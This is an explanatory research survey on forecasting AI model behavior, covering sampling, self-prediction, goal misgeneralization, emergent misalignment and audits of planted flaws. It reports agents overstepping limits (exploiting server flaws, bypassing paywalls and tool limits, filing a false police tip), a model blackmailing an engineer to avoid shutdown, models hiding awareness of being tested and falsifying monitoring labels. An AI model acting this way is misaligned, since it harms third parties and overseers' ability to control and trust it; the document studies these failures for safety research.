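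Even a faithful replay can miss rare events. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it, and someone still has to notice it. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehavior and found none. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of any one kind at 0.0004%, but they claim a looser limit of 0.003%. This is because they assume their search reliably detects a new kind only if it appears at least ten times, and they allow for as many as ten new kinds.

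### Predicting individual cases

A frequency gives the same forecast for every case in a group. To get a forecast for each task, developers can train an *assessor*, a separate model that predicts how the original model will do. They run the original model on many tasks, record whether it succeeded or what it answered, and train the assessor to predict this outcome from the task's description. The assessor can then estimate the chance of failure on a new task before the model attempts it. Neither method involves attributing goals to the model.

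An assessor's forecasts generalize only as far as the patterns in its training data hold. Suppose a coding model fails mostly on long programs, and the long programs in the sample are also the oldest. The sample then doesn't show whether length or age causes the failures. The assessor can still forecast well as long as the two go together, but it will forecast poorly for a long new program if age was the real cause. The random forest that predicted lottery valuations had the same problem when the lotteries changed.

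Williams and colleagues built a simple learned predictor for whole models, and their study gives a clear example of how it can fail. For each kind of forbidden content, they used three earlier models to fit a formula that predicts how often it appears in real conversations from the share of difficult prompts on which a model misbehaves. They then applied the formulas to GPT-5.4.

On prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, the earlier models had misbehaved between 7.7% and 16.3% of the time. GPT-5.4's share rounded to zero, far outside that range, and the formula forecast 0.7 cases per 100,000 real replies. The actual rate was 11.4. The previous model's rate of 13.3 and the replay's 12.0 were both much closer. Three models are very little data for a formula, so this is weak evidence against assessors in general, but it shows that a learned predictor can greatly underestimate misbehavior when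 a model gets a perfect test score.

Developers could test for this weakness by leaving a whole kind of task out of the assessor's training data, such as every task in one programming language, and measuring how much the log loss rises on those tasks. Testing on held-out tasks of the same kind as the training tasks would not reveal it. Chan also proposes comparing the assessor with a control group of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. If the assessor can't predict the model's results on unfamiliar tasks better than these people can, its success on familiar tasks gives little reason to trust it in deployment.

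### Claude on live websites

All these forecasts depend on future situations resembling the sample in whatever ways affect the model's behavior. If they differ in one of those ways, more data of the same kind won't help, as with the coding agent's untested deadlines. The model also has to stay the same, since even narrow further training can change its behavior in other areas.

An agent with access to the internet can easily end up somewhere new. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a report on what its models had done during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action:

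- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behavior was much less serious than in earlier incidents, in which Claude models had gained access to outside computer systems.

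In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that on a Philadelphia police page, the model filled out a form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

A forecaster might have started from Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic says it wants the model to be honest and avoid harm. Anyone who took this as a description of Claude's actual behavior would have thought a false murder tip almost impossible. The constitution may still predict most of what Claude does, and a few incidents can't rule that out. But it describes what training aims for, and a forecaster also needs to know how often training fails in a given setting.

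Earlier samples gave more warning. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of test results for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring had found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. Even a rate this low can matter, because an agent may produce hundreds of outputs in a single task. If the rate were 0.01% and the outputs were independent, a run of 1,000 outputs would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one such action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports that models had exploited mistakes in the setup of the company's test environments, though without compromising any outside system.

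Someone could have predicted from these samples that Claude would eventually work around some restriction. The samples would have been less useful for predicting a tip to the police, because they did not measure how often a model submits forms on strangers' websites.

The right rate also depends on which runs a forecaster counts. Three sets of records from 2026 give very different answers:

| Records | What happened | Rate |
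|---|---|---|
| **Broad search of Anthropic's transcripts** | 4 incidents of unauthorized access in about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| **First search, of cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access** | 3 such incidents in about 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| **One test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute** | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

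The first two rows come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and the third from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rows aren't directly comparable, because they cover different models and the last one counts a wider range of actions, but most of the difference probably comes from the settings. In a great many of the 481 million transcripts, Claude couldn't reach the internet. In the UK AISI test, Claude had a hacking task, was deliberately given internet access, and had none of the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

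A developer planning another test of that kind should start from the rate of 9 in 43, even though so few runs leave a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. The huge sample gives a more precise estimate, but of a different rate. That estimate also depended on finding the incidents, and the first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident.

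A theory of Claude's goals might have connected these cases better than a tally. If Claude gives finishing a task more weight than respecting a restriction, it should exploit software flaws, avoid fees and get around the limits of its tools, even if nobody has counted instances of all three. But this explanation is easy to construct after seeing the cases, and it fits the police tip less well. The model's task was to carry out actions on web pages, so it may have submitted the form without recognizing any restriction.

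Developers could test the explanation in a closed copy of the web, using questions whose answers are behind a paywall. In half of the runs, a free page would also give the answer. If Claude bypasses paywalls in order to finish the task, it should do so mostly when there is no free page. A forecaster who knew only the average rate from earlier runs would predict the same rate in both halves.

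## Asking a model to predict its own behavior

Developers could ask Claude about paywalls instead of building a closed copy of the web. They could ask it to report a value, such as how much it cares about access restrictions, and predict its behavior from that, or they could describe a particular page and ask what it would do. A model might predict its own actions better than any observer can, because the same network would answer the question and face the paywall.

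### Two models predict the same model

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for this advantage by training two models to predict one of them. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target and GPT-4o as the observer, the experiment goes as follows:

1. Train Llama on 30,000 questions about its own short answers. Each question quotes a prompt, such as a list of animals to continue, and asks for a property of the answer Llama would give, such as its second character.
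2. Record how the trained Llama answers, since the training slightly changes its behavior, and train GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama.
3. Ask both models about Llama's answers to kinds of prompts that neither saw in training, and compare their predictions with what Llama does.

The questions ask for a property of the answer because a model that had to predict its whole answer could just answer the prompt. Neither model may write out reasoning first.

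| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| **GPT-4o** | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain the result. More data would probably not have helped the observer, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the advantage depended on training. Before training, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6% of the time, and the untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. For GPT-3.5, the advantage was less than one percentage point even after training.

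The trained models also learned information that their training examples did not contain. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect forecast of the second character would be 70% "a" and 30% "e". The training examples gave only the most common answer, yet on this task Llama's forecast probabilities were off by 8.7 points on average, compared with 21.3 for an observer model trained on Llama's behavior and 23.0 for Llama before training.

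In another test, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training included no questions about the model's own behavior, but it changed how the model answered other prompts too. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. A forecaster relying on a tally from before the change would have kept predicting the old behavior.

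These successes all come from tasks with short answers. When the researchers asked models to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response, the models did no better than guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by *self-simulation*, in which it internally computes the beginning of its answer and uses that to predict the property. It can do this for one word but probably not for a whole review.

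The advantage also disappeared for a behavior that matters more to developers. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same behavior in Llama. Guessing would have been 50% accurate.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that self-prediction is unnecessary when running the actual question takes a second. The coding agent's developers would find it useful for a repair that takes hours or an action too dangerous to try, but those cases are the furthest from the ones in which self-prediction worked.

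### Self-knowledge or resemblance

A model might predict its own behavior better than another model can simply because the two models work differently. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared models with nearly identical ones, including copies that differ only in their random starting point. The study covered 21 open models, without the training that Binder and colleagues used.

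For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured each model's preference directly, from the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. They also asked each model which sentence was better. They then correlated the stated preferences of each model A with the direct preferences of each model B, including the case where A and B are the same. In simplified form, their analysis fits

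correlation = a + b · (similarity of A and B) + c · (1 if A and B are the same model, otherwise 0)

If models have special access to their own preferences, c, the effect of being the same model beyond similarity, should be positive. Similarity between models raised the correlation, but being the same model did not raise it further. A model's correlation with itself never exceeded 0.25. An experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result.

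This shows that Binder and colleagues needed a closer comparison than Llama with GPT-4o, but it doesn't refute them, since training might create an ability that untrained models lack. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to the concepts each model has learned rather than to any awareness of its own processing. A forecaster can use an accurate self-simulation whether or not it counts as introspection. But if resemblance explains the advantage, the forecaster could instead use a similar model whose behavior is already on record.

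Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, tested models on another simple question. Models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature, which controls how random their output is, was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and other models that saw the same sentence did just as well.

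Later studies have used questions closer to those a developer might ask. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that a misleading remark would not affect their answer to a simple math problem. The remark changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini's in all 10. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% probability that its code would use one of certain built-in functions, but only one of the five programs it wrote did.

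Training made three open models better at predicting their own behavior, but it did not consistently give them an advantage over observers. A trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, although a different pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction on one task. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise reports no consistent advantage when models predict whether their own answers will be correct.

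### The model's word against outside forecasts

An observer doesn't have to be another model trained on thousands of examples. *Strangers to Themselves* compares self-predictions with several cheaper alternatives, using 12 models and nine tests of behavior such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. Each test covers many situations, and a good forecaster should be able to tell in which of them a model misbehaves more often. In the sycophancy test, for example, the situations are school and university subjects, and the forecaster predicts how often the model abandons a correct answer in each. These are the average correlations between forecast and actual rates:

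| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| **The model's prediction from a description of the situation** | 0.04 |
| **The model's answer about which of its values would win** | 0.09 |
| **The model's actions in newly invented scenarios of the same kind** | 0.14 |
| **The model's prediction after seeing its own record in other situations** | 0.19 |
| **The model's prediction after seeing the exact test questions** | 0.24 |
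| **Another model's prediction from the same record in other situations** | 0.28 |
| **The average behavior of other models in the same situations** | 0.53 |

A model's predictions of its own acts have therefore forecast its behavior better than its reported values have, but only when the model saw the situation itself. When it saw only a description, its predictions were no better than its answers about values. In Kocielnik and colleagues' questionnaires, questions about a specific behavior also predicted behavior better than questions about general traits. The rankings Slama and colleagues measured did predict donation advice almost perfectly, but giving that advice required nearly the same comparison as the rankings.

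The most successful forecast used other models' results on the same questions, without querying the target model. A developer who can run other models on those questions can usually run the target model too, so this forecast is most useful when results for earlier models already exist. It also works only where models behave alike. Its correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking but −0.09 on one of the tests of agents breaking rules, where the model's own prediction from the exact questions reached only 0.11.

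Asking a model what it would do in a specific situation can be more informative than observing its actions in the wrong situations. The model's answers about the exact test questions predicted the test results better than its behavior in invented scenarios did, even though the scenarios resembled the real tests in their general description. The exception was tests of whether agents turn against the company that deploys them, where the correlation was 0.56 for the invented scenarios and 0.18 for the model's answers.

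When a model and an outside analyst received the same record of the model's behavior, the analyst predicted its behavior more accurately. The model apparently had no private information to add. Models were also biased, giving rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

*AgentHabit* (2026) reports a large gap of this kind for agents doing everyday tasks. When 14 models were asked how they typically handle their own mistakes, 96.4% of their answers said they openly admit them. In the recorded tasks, the rate of open admission was 22.9%. Some gap could appear even if the answers were accurate, because a model that admits slightly more than half its mistakes could truthfully call this typical every time. But that doesn't explain most of this gap, since open admission was the most common behavior in only one of the 14 models.

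*Strangers to Themselves* also tested whether training a model on a record of its own behavior helps. The training improved predictions of the recorded behavior but also changed that behavior, so the models' predictions partly described what they used to do. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's predictions did follow its changed behavior. This may be because a model can compute a single short answer while predicting it. A rate across many situations comes only from running the model in all of them, so the model can't compute it while making a prediction.

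### Describing a tendency learned in training

Models are better at describing some tendencies they acquired in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, without training them to describe the behavior. The models could still describe it, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure." In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained models to give certain weights to the features of the options in a decision. These models could also report the weights accurately. Further training made their reports more accurate, including reports about other complex decisions.

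In their paper on grammar, Song and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the first result. The models' original training text may already connect insecure code with people admitting that they write dangerous code. Training on insecure code could then make such admissions more likely without the model examining its own behavior. This explanation fits Plunkett and colleagues' result less well, because ordinary text is unlikely to connect a set of decisions with the particular weights behind them.

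Another explanation, from work that *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) summarizes, is that narrow training can act like a constant push on the model's internal activity. If the push is present whatever the prompt is, it can influence both the code the model writes and its description of that code. The same work found that self-descriptions become less reliable when the behavior appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. This limits their value for forecasting, because sampling easily finds a tendency that shows up everywhere but can easily miss one that depends on an unknown trigger.

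A model's ordinary preferences seem harder to put into words than a tendency learned from narrow training. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models write descriptions of themselves and gave each description to other models as a system prompt. Those models then answered 110 questions, such as whether a nation should put its own poorest citizens first or send aid wherever the need is greatest. A fidelity of 1 means that the model given the description chose each option exactly as often as the model that wrote it.

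Without any description, different models had an average fidelity of 0.892 to each other. With a 500-word self-description, the average fell to 0.875. Longer descriptions did not help, and neither did telling the readers to answer as the described model would.

Samples of the writer's choices did not clearly help either. After seeing 50 to 57 of the writer's answers, three models answered other questions with an average fidelity of 0.855, compared with 0.863 when they saw none. Fidelity rose to 0.960 when the samples included the writer's answers to the test questions, so the models could use answers that applied directly. A statistical model might extract more information from 50 choices than a language model that has to imitate them, so this result is weaker evidence about action-based forecasts than about self-descriptions.

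Self-descriptions did work for preferences that came from a short written policy. Babu and colleagues instructed models to follow policies of about 150 words, one of which favored caution and human oversight. The self-descriptions they wrote under these instructions raised other models' fidelity by 0.185, nearly as much as the policies themselves did (0.198). A model can evidently pass on a rule in its prompt. Its usual preferences may not follow any rule short enough to state, or they may follow one that it cannot state.

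### Explaining one answer to predict the next

A forecaster can also ask a model why it did something and use the explanation to predict what it will do in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Another language model then predicts the first model's decision for a second patient who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. It predicts once after seeing only the first decision and once after also seeing the explanation.

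The researchers express the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The normalized gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

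Most of this gain did not depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the substitutes kept roughly 88% to 95% of the gain across the five model families. The normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. An explanation seems to help mainly by spelling out plausible reasons for the answer. The part of the gain lost with the substitutes was small but appeared in every family, and it is some of the best evidence that a model's words contain information about itself that an observer lacks.

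Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with a normalized gain of 6%, and most useful for diagnosing diabetes, with 43%. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

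*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the concern that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanations they receive. This matters less for Mayne and colleagues' results because they subtract the accuracy without explanations from the accuracy with them, so a predictor that ignored the explanations would show no gain. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests human predictors as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

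In the main comparison, the predictor had seen only one of the model's answers. A developer can often collect many more, and an explanation might add little once the predictor has seen how the model judged twenty similar patients. Explanations are more promising as a way to choose which cases to try next. If the coding agent says it skipped a test because the deadline was an hour away, its developers can remove the deadline and run the task again.

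Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an automated investigator to run thousands of such checks. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. To test whether the parameter names "max" and "min" were responsible, the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", and the error then occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. Training models to predict the outcomes of these experiments improved their predictions about new cases, including conversations from a different source. But the researchers point out that anyone who can run the model can try the edit instead of asking for a prediction.

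## Experiments on models whose training is known

Researchers who control a model's training, and not only its prompt, know what the model learned from. They can therefore work out what each method would have predicted and compare that with what the model does. The model may still learn something quite different from what they intended.

### An agent that learned to go right

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any, so the goals "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same actions. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skillfully,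 but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. The agent can't answer questions about its values, but an observer could have made several other forecasts before the coin moved.

| Basis of the forecast | Where the agent should go | Correct? |
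|---|---|---|
| **The reward its trainers used** | To the coin | No |
| **How often it reached the coin in training** | To the coin | No |
| **Which way it moved in training** | To the right | Yes |
| **A reward inferred from its play in training** | Either, since both goals fit | Undecided |
| **Its internal estimates of future reward** | To the wall at the right end | Partly |

The two tallies count the same runs but lead to contradictory forecasts once the coin is moved. Someone who forecasts from actions has to decide whether to record an action as "moved right" or "reached the coin", and the training levels give no reason to prefer either description.

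The internal estimates come from the *critic*, the part of the training method that predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. The other part, the *actor*, chooses the actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had not learned to associate the coin with reward either.

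The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an actor that pursued what the critic rated highly would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. A forecaster relying on the critic's estimates would have correctly predicted how the agent treated the coin, but not that it would pass through the wall.

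In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels reached the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A script that only moved right, with random jumps, reached it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path, so the agent's success rate is little evidence that it was trying to reach the coin. A forecaster who was 99% sure that the agent would get each coin would have had an average log loss of 1.89, much worse than the 0.69 from giving each coin a 50% chance.

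Attributing goals to an agent can still help explain its competent behavior, provided that the observer also considers goals the trainers didn't intend. In a simple grid world, Langosco and colleagues compared an explanation that considers every square as a possible goal with one that considers policies without goals. For an agent that walked competently to where its goal used to be, the log loss over the whole path was 14.1 with goals and 30 without. For an agent that had memorized a route and got lost when its starting point changed, the figures were 72 and 69. These losses were calculated on paths taken after the environment changed, so they measure how well each explanation fits the behavior, not how well it would have predicted it.

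### How much variation is enough

The identifiability problem applies to training too. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so they could not teach the agent to prefer the coin to that end. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

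A little variation in training isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, the agent still headed for the corner. It stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large. Developers of the coding agent might include a few training tasks where meeting the deadline conflicts with repairing the fault, but they would have to test whether a few are enough.

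In some experiments, an agent's past actions were not enough to predict its choice. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, neither of which it had seen before. It chose the gem 89% of the time. To predict this, a forecaster would have needed to know that this kind of network learns color more readily than shape.

In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the ratio was reversed, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A forecaster who had noted that the agent picked up every key it could would have predicted this, while one who relied on the reward for chests would have expected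 it to leave the extra keys.

### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Language models can also learn behavior that their training examples don't show. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a fairly small set of examples. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) covers three models, each fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data. Each model answered 168 questions outside its training subject, giving eight answers per question. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. A forecaster who expected the models only to repeat the actions in their training data would have predicted bad medical answers from the first model and little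 change on other subjects.

A tally of the model's earlier behavior would not have given a better forecast. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text four models were first trained on, including how much of it showed AI systems behaving well. This changed how often the models misbehaved before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, all four became broadly misaligned, including those that had misbehaved much less often, and their worst answers were about equally extreme.

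The three models in the first study also changed in similar ways. The researchers took pairs of answers to the same question, one aligned and one misaligned, and measured how much fine-tuning raised the log-likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. On ten held-out pairs, the average increase was 0.290 for the medical model, 0.296 for the financial model and 0.290 for the sports model, even though the medical model had written all the answers. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that different kinds of narrow training can produce a shared tendency.

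### A character or a list of actions

One explanation is that the training strengthens a character that the model already learned from books and websites. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern of internal activity, named the "toxic persona", that is most strongly activated by quotations from morally questionable characters. Prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by changing the character it plays also activate the pattern. Of the patterns the researchers examined, amplifying this one was the most effective way to make the original model misbehave.

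In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after such fine-tuning. The training had strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an ordinary model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in a misaligned model brought its rate back almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

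This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behavior followed. Knowing a model's character, rather than only a list of its actions, gives a forecaster an indication of which other behaviors to expect. A model that has learned to give dangerous medical advice like a villain may also lie or seek power, even if nobody has measured either behavior.

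If a model adopts a character, its misaligned answers should also cluster within conversations. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 27% of the time and is asked five questions in a row. If each answer is independent, all five will be fine in about 21% of conversations. If the model instead adopts one character for the whole conversation, either one that always misbehaves or one that never does, all five will be fine in 73% of conversations and all five will be bad in the rest. The average rate is the same in both cases, so single answers can't distinguish them.

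The misbehavior varies too much to fit the simplest version of this account, in which one bad character appears equally often everywhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which different fine-tuning made models misbehave in qualitatively different ways, and calls the reason for the broad effect contested.

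Emergent misalignment doesn't appear reliably. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce it in 12 open models. They found consistent misalignment in only two, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. A forecaster relying on the successful experiments would have greatly overestimated how often it occurs in smaller models. The character explanation would also have to account for these failures, since the smaller models were presumably trained on text about villains too.

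Zhang and colleagues found a way to forecast part of the unevenness without naming a character. They recorded the models' internal activity on each test question before the narrow fine-tuning, and from it they could predict how aligned the answers would be afterward. A developer could use this kind of predictor to choose which questions to check first after a new round of training. Building it requires measuring the answers of at least one fine-tuned model, so it doesn't replace sampling.

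*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* argues for measuring the change from the original model rather than the final rate. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 12% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. If the rate was 10% before, and harmless medical data would have raised it to 11%, the bad advice can account for at most one percentage point. A forecaster needs all three figures to predict what similar training will do to another model.

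### Looking for a planted flaw

Safety training can reduce misbehavior but make what remains harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* summarizes a study by Dubiński and colleagues of three mitigations that developers use in practice. All three lowered the rate of misalignment, but they also made some of it conditional on triggers in the prompt, including harmless ones. A forecast based on ordinary test questions would therefore underestimate misalignment.

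Researchers practice auditing on models in which someone has deliberately planted a flaw. Auditors try to find the flaw, and the people who trained the model can say whether they succeeded. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool for such audits out of two language models. The first describes the audited model's internal activity in words. The second tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone, and training rewards both for accuracy.

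In an automated test that required a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it and could succeed even without access to the training data. The tool also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. A forecaster who knew this would give less weight to the model's good behavior in those cases.

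Tools of this kind may become more important as models put less of their thinking into words. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, take a simpler approach and compare individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, which also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. They found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead, so counting wrong answers after such training would make the model look safer than it is.

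An auditor can find a flaw in a model without being able to predict how often it will affect the model's behavior. For example, they might correctly conclude that a coding agent gives too much weight to deadlines but not know whether it will skip 5% or 50% of failing tests under pressure. To measure how much an audit improves forecasts, researchers could give all forecasters the same sample of the model's actions, give only half of them the audit's conclusions, and compare the two groups' log loss on new tasks.

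### Teaching the reasons for good behavior

Developers can train good behavior into a model as well as flaws, then test how far it generalizes. In a fictional test, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this behavior from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of invented scenarios, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

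They trained copies of the model on different examples. The amounts are in *tokens*, the pieces of words that language models process.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | None | 22% |
| **Resisting temptation in similar scenarios** | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| **The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers** | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
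| **The same, with more examples** | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| **Advising users who face an ethical dilemma** | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The roughly 10,000 examples in the second row all showed the model behaving well in a situation much like the test, but they had surprisingly little effect. They worked much better when the researchers got the model to explain its ethical reasons.

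Training on advice is the most interesting case for forecasting because it least resembles the test. In the training conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the model only writes a reply, while in the test the model faces the dilemma itself and can act on it with tools. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior.

The model trained on 85 million tokens matched the model trained on advice conversations on the three scenarios, but not on the broader assessment. Its training answers also gave reasons, so reasons alone don't explain why the advice training carried over further. The advice conversations also cover a different range of situations, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the reasons.

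Two models with the same score on a test can therefore behave differently elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues saw this in released models too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A forecaster who relied on the blackmail rate would have missed this difference, because test results are a poor sample of behavior elsewhere when developers have trained the model on something close to the test.

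### From a written description to conduct

Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't directly discuss blackmail scenarios and the stories were not about blackmail. Someone who had read the documents could have predicted that the rate would fall, but not that the model would still resort to blackmail in almost a fifth of the tests.

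The researchers compared this with an earlier auditing game, in which training a model to show some of a character's traits also led it to show the others. In that game, a forecaster with a full description of the character would have had an advantage over one who knew only which traits the training had covered.

Experimental versions of Claude that recalled the constitution better when quizzed also gave better answers to open questions about values and did better on the blackmail test. This is a rare case in which what a model says about its values predicts what it does in a very different situation. But some versions had learned from more of the documents than others, which probably improved both their answers and their behavior. The quiz could help a developer choose between versions, but there is no evidence yet that it can predict the situations in which a given version will misbehave.

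The effect lasted when the researchers continued with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. They do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its later training encouraged that. They also note that Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0% on their scenarios doesn't rule out harmful actions elsewhere. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

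### When character training stays narrow

Lindsey gives a less encouraging account of the same company's experience. He writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If that is typical, a developer can't assume that Claude will act on a value when it works alone on a server just because it does so in conversations.

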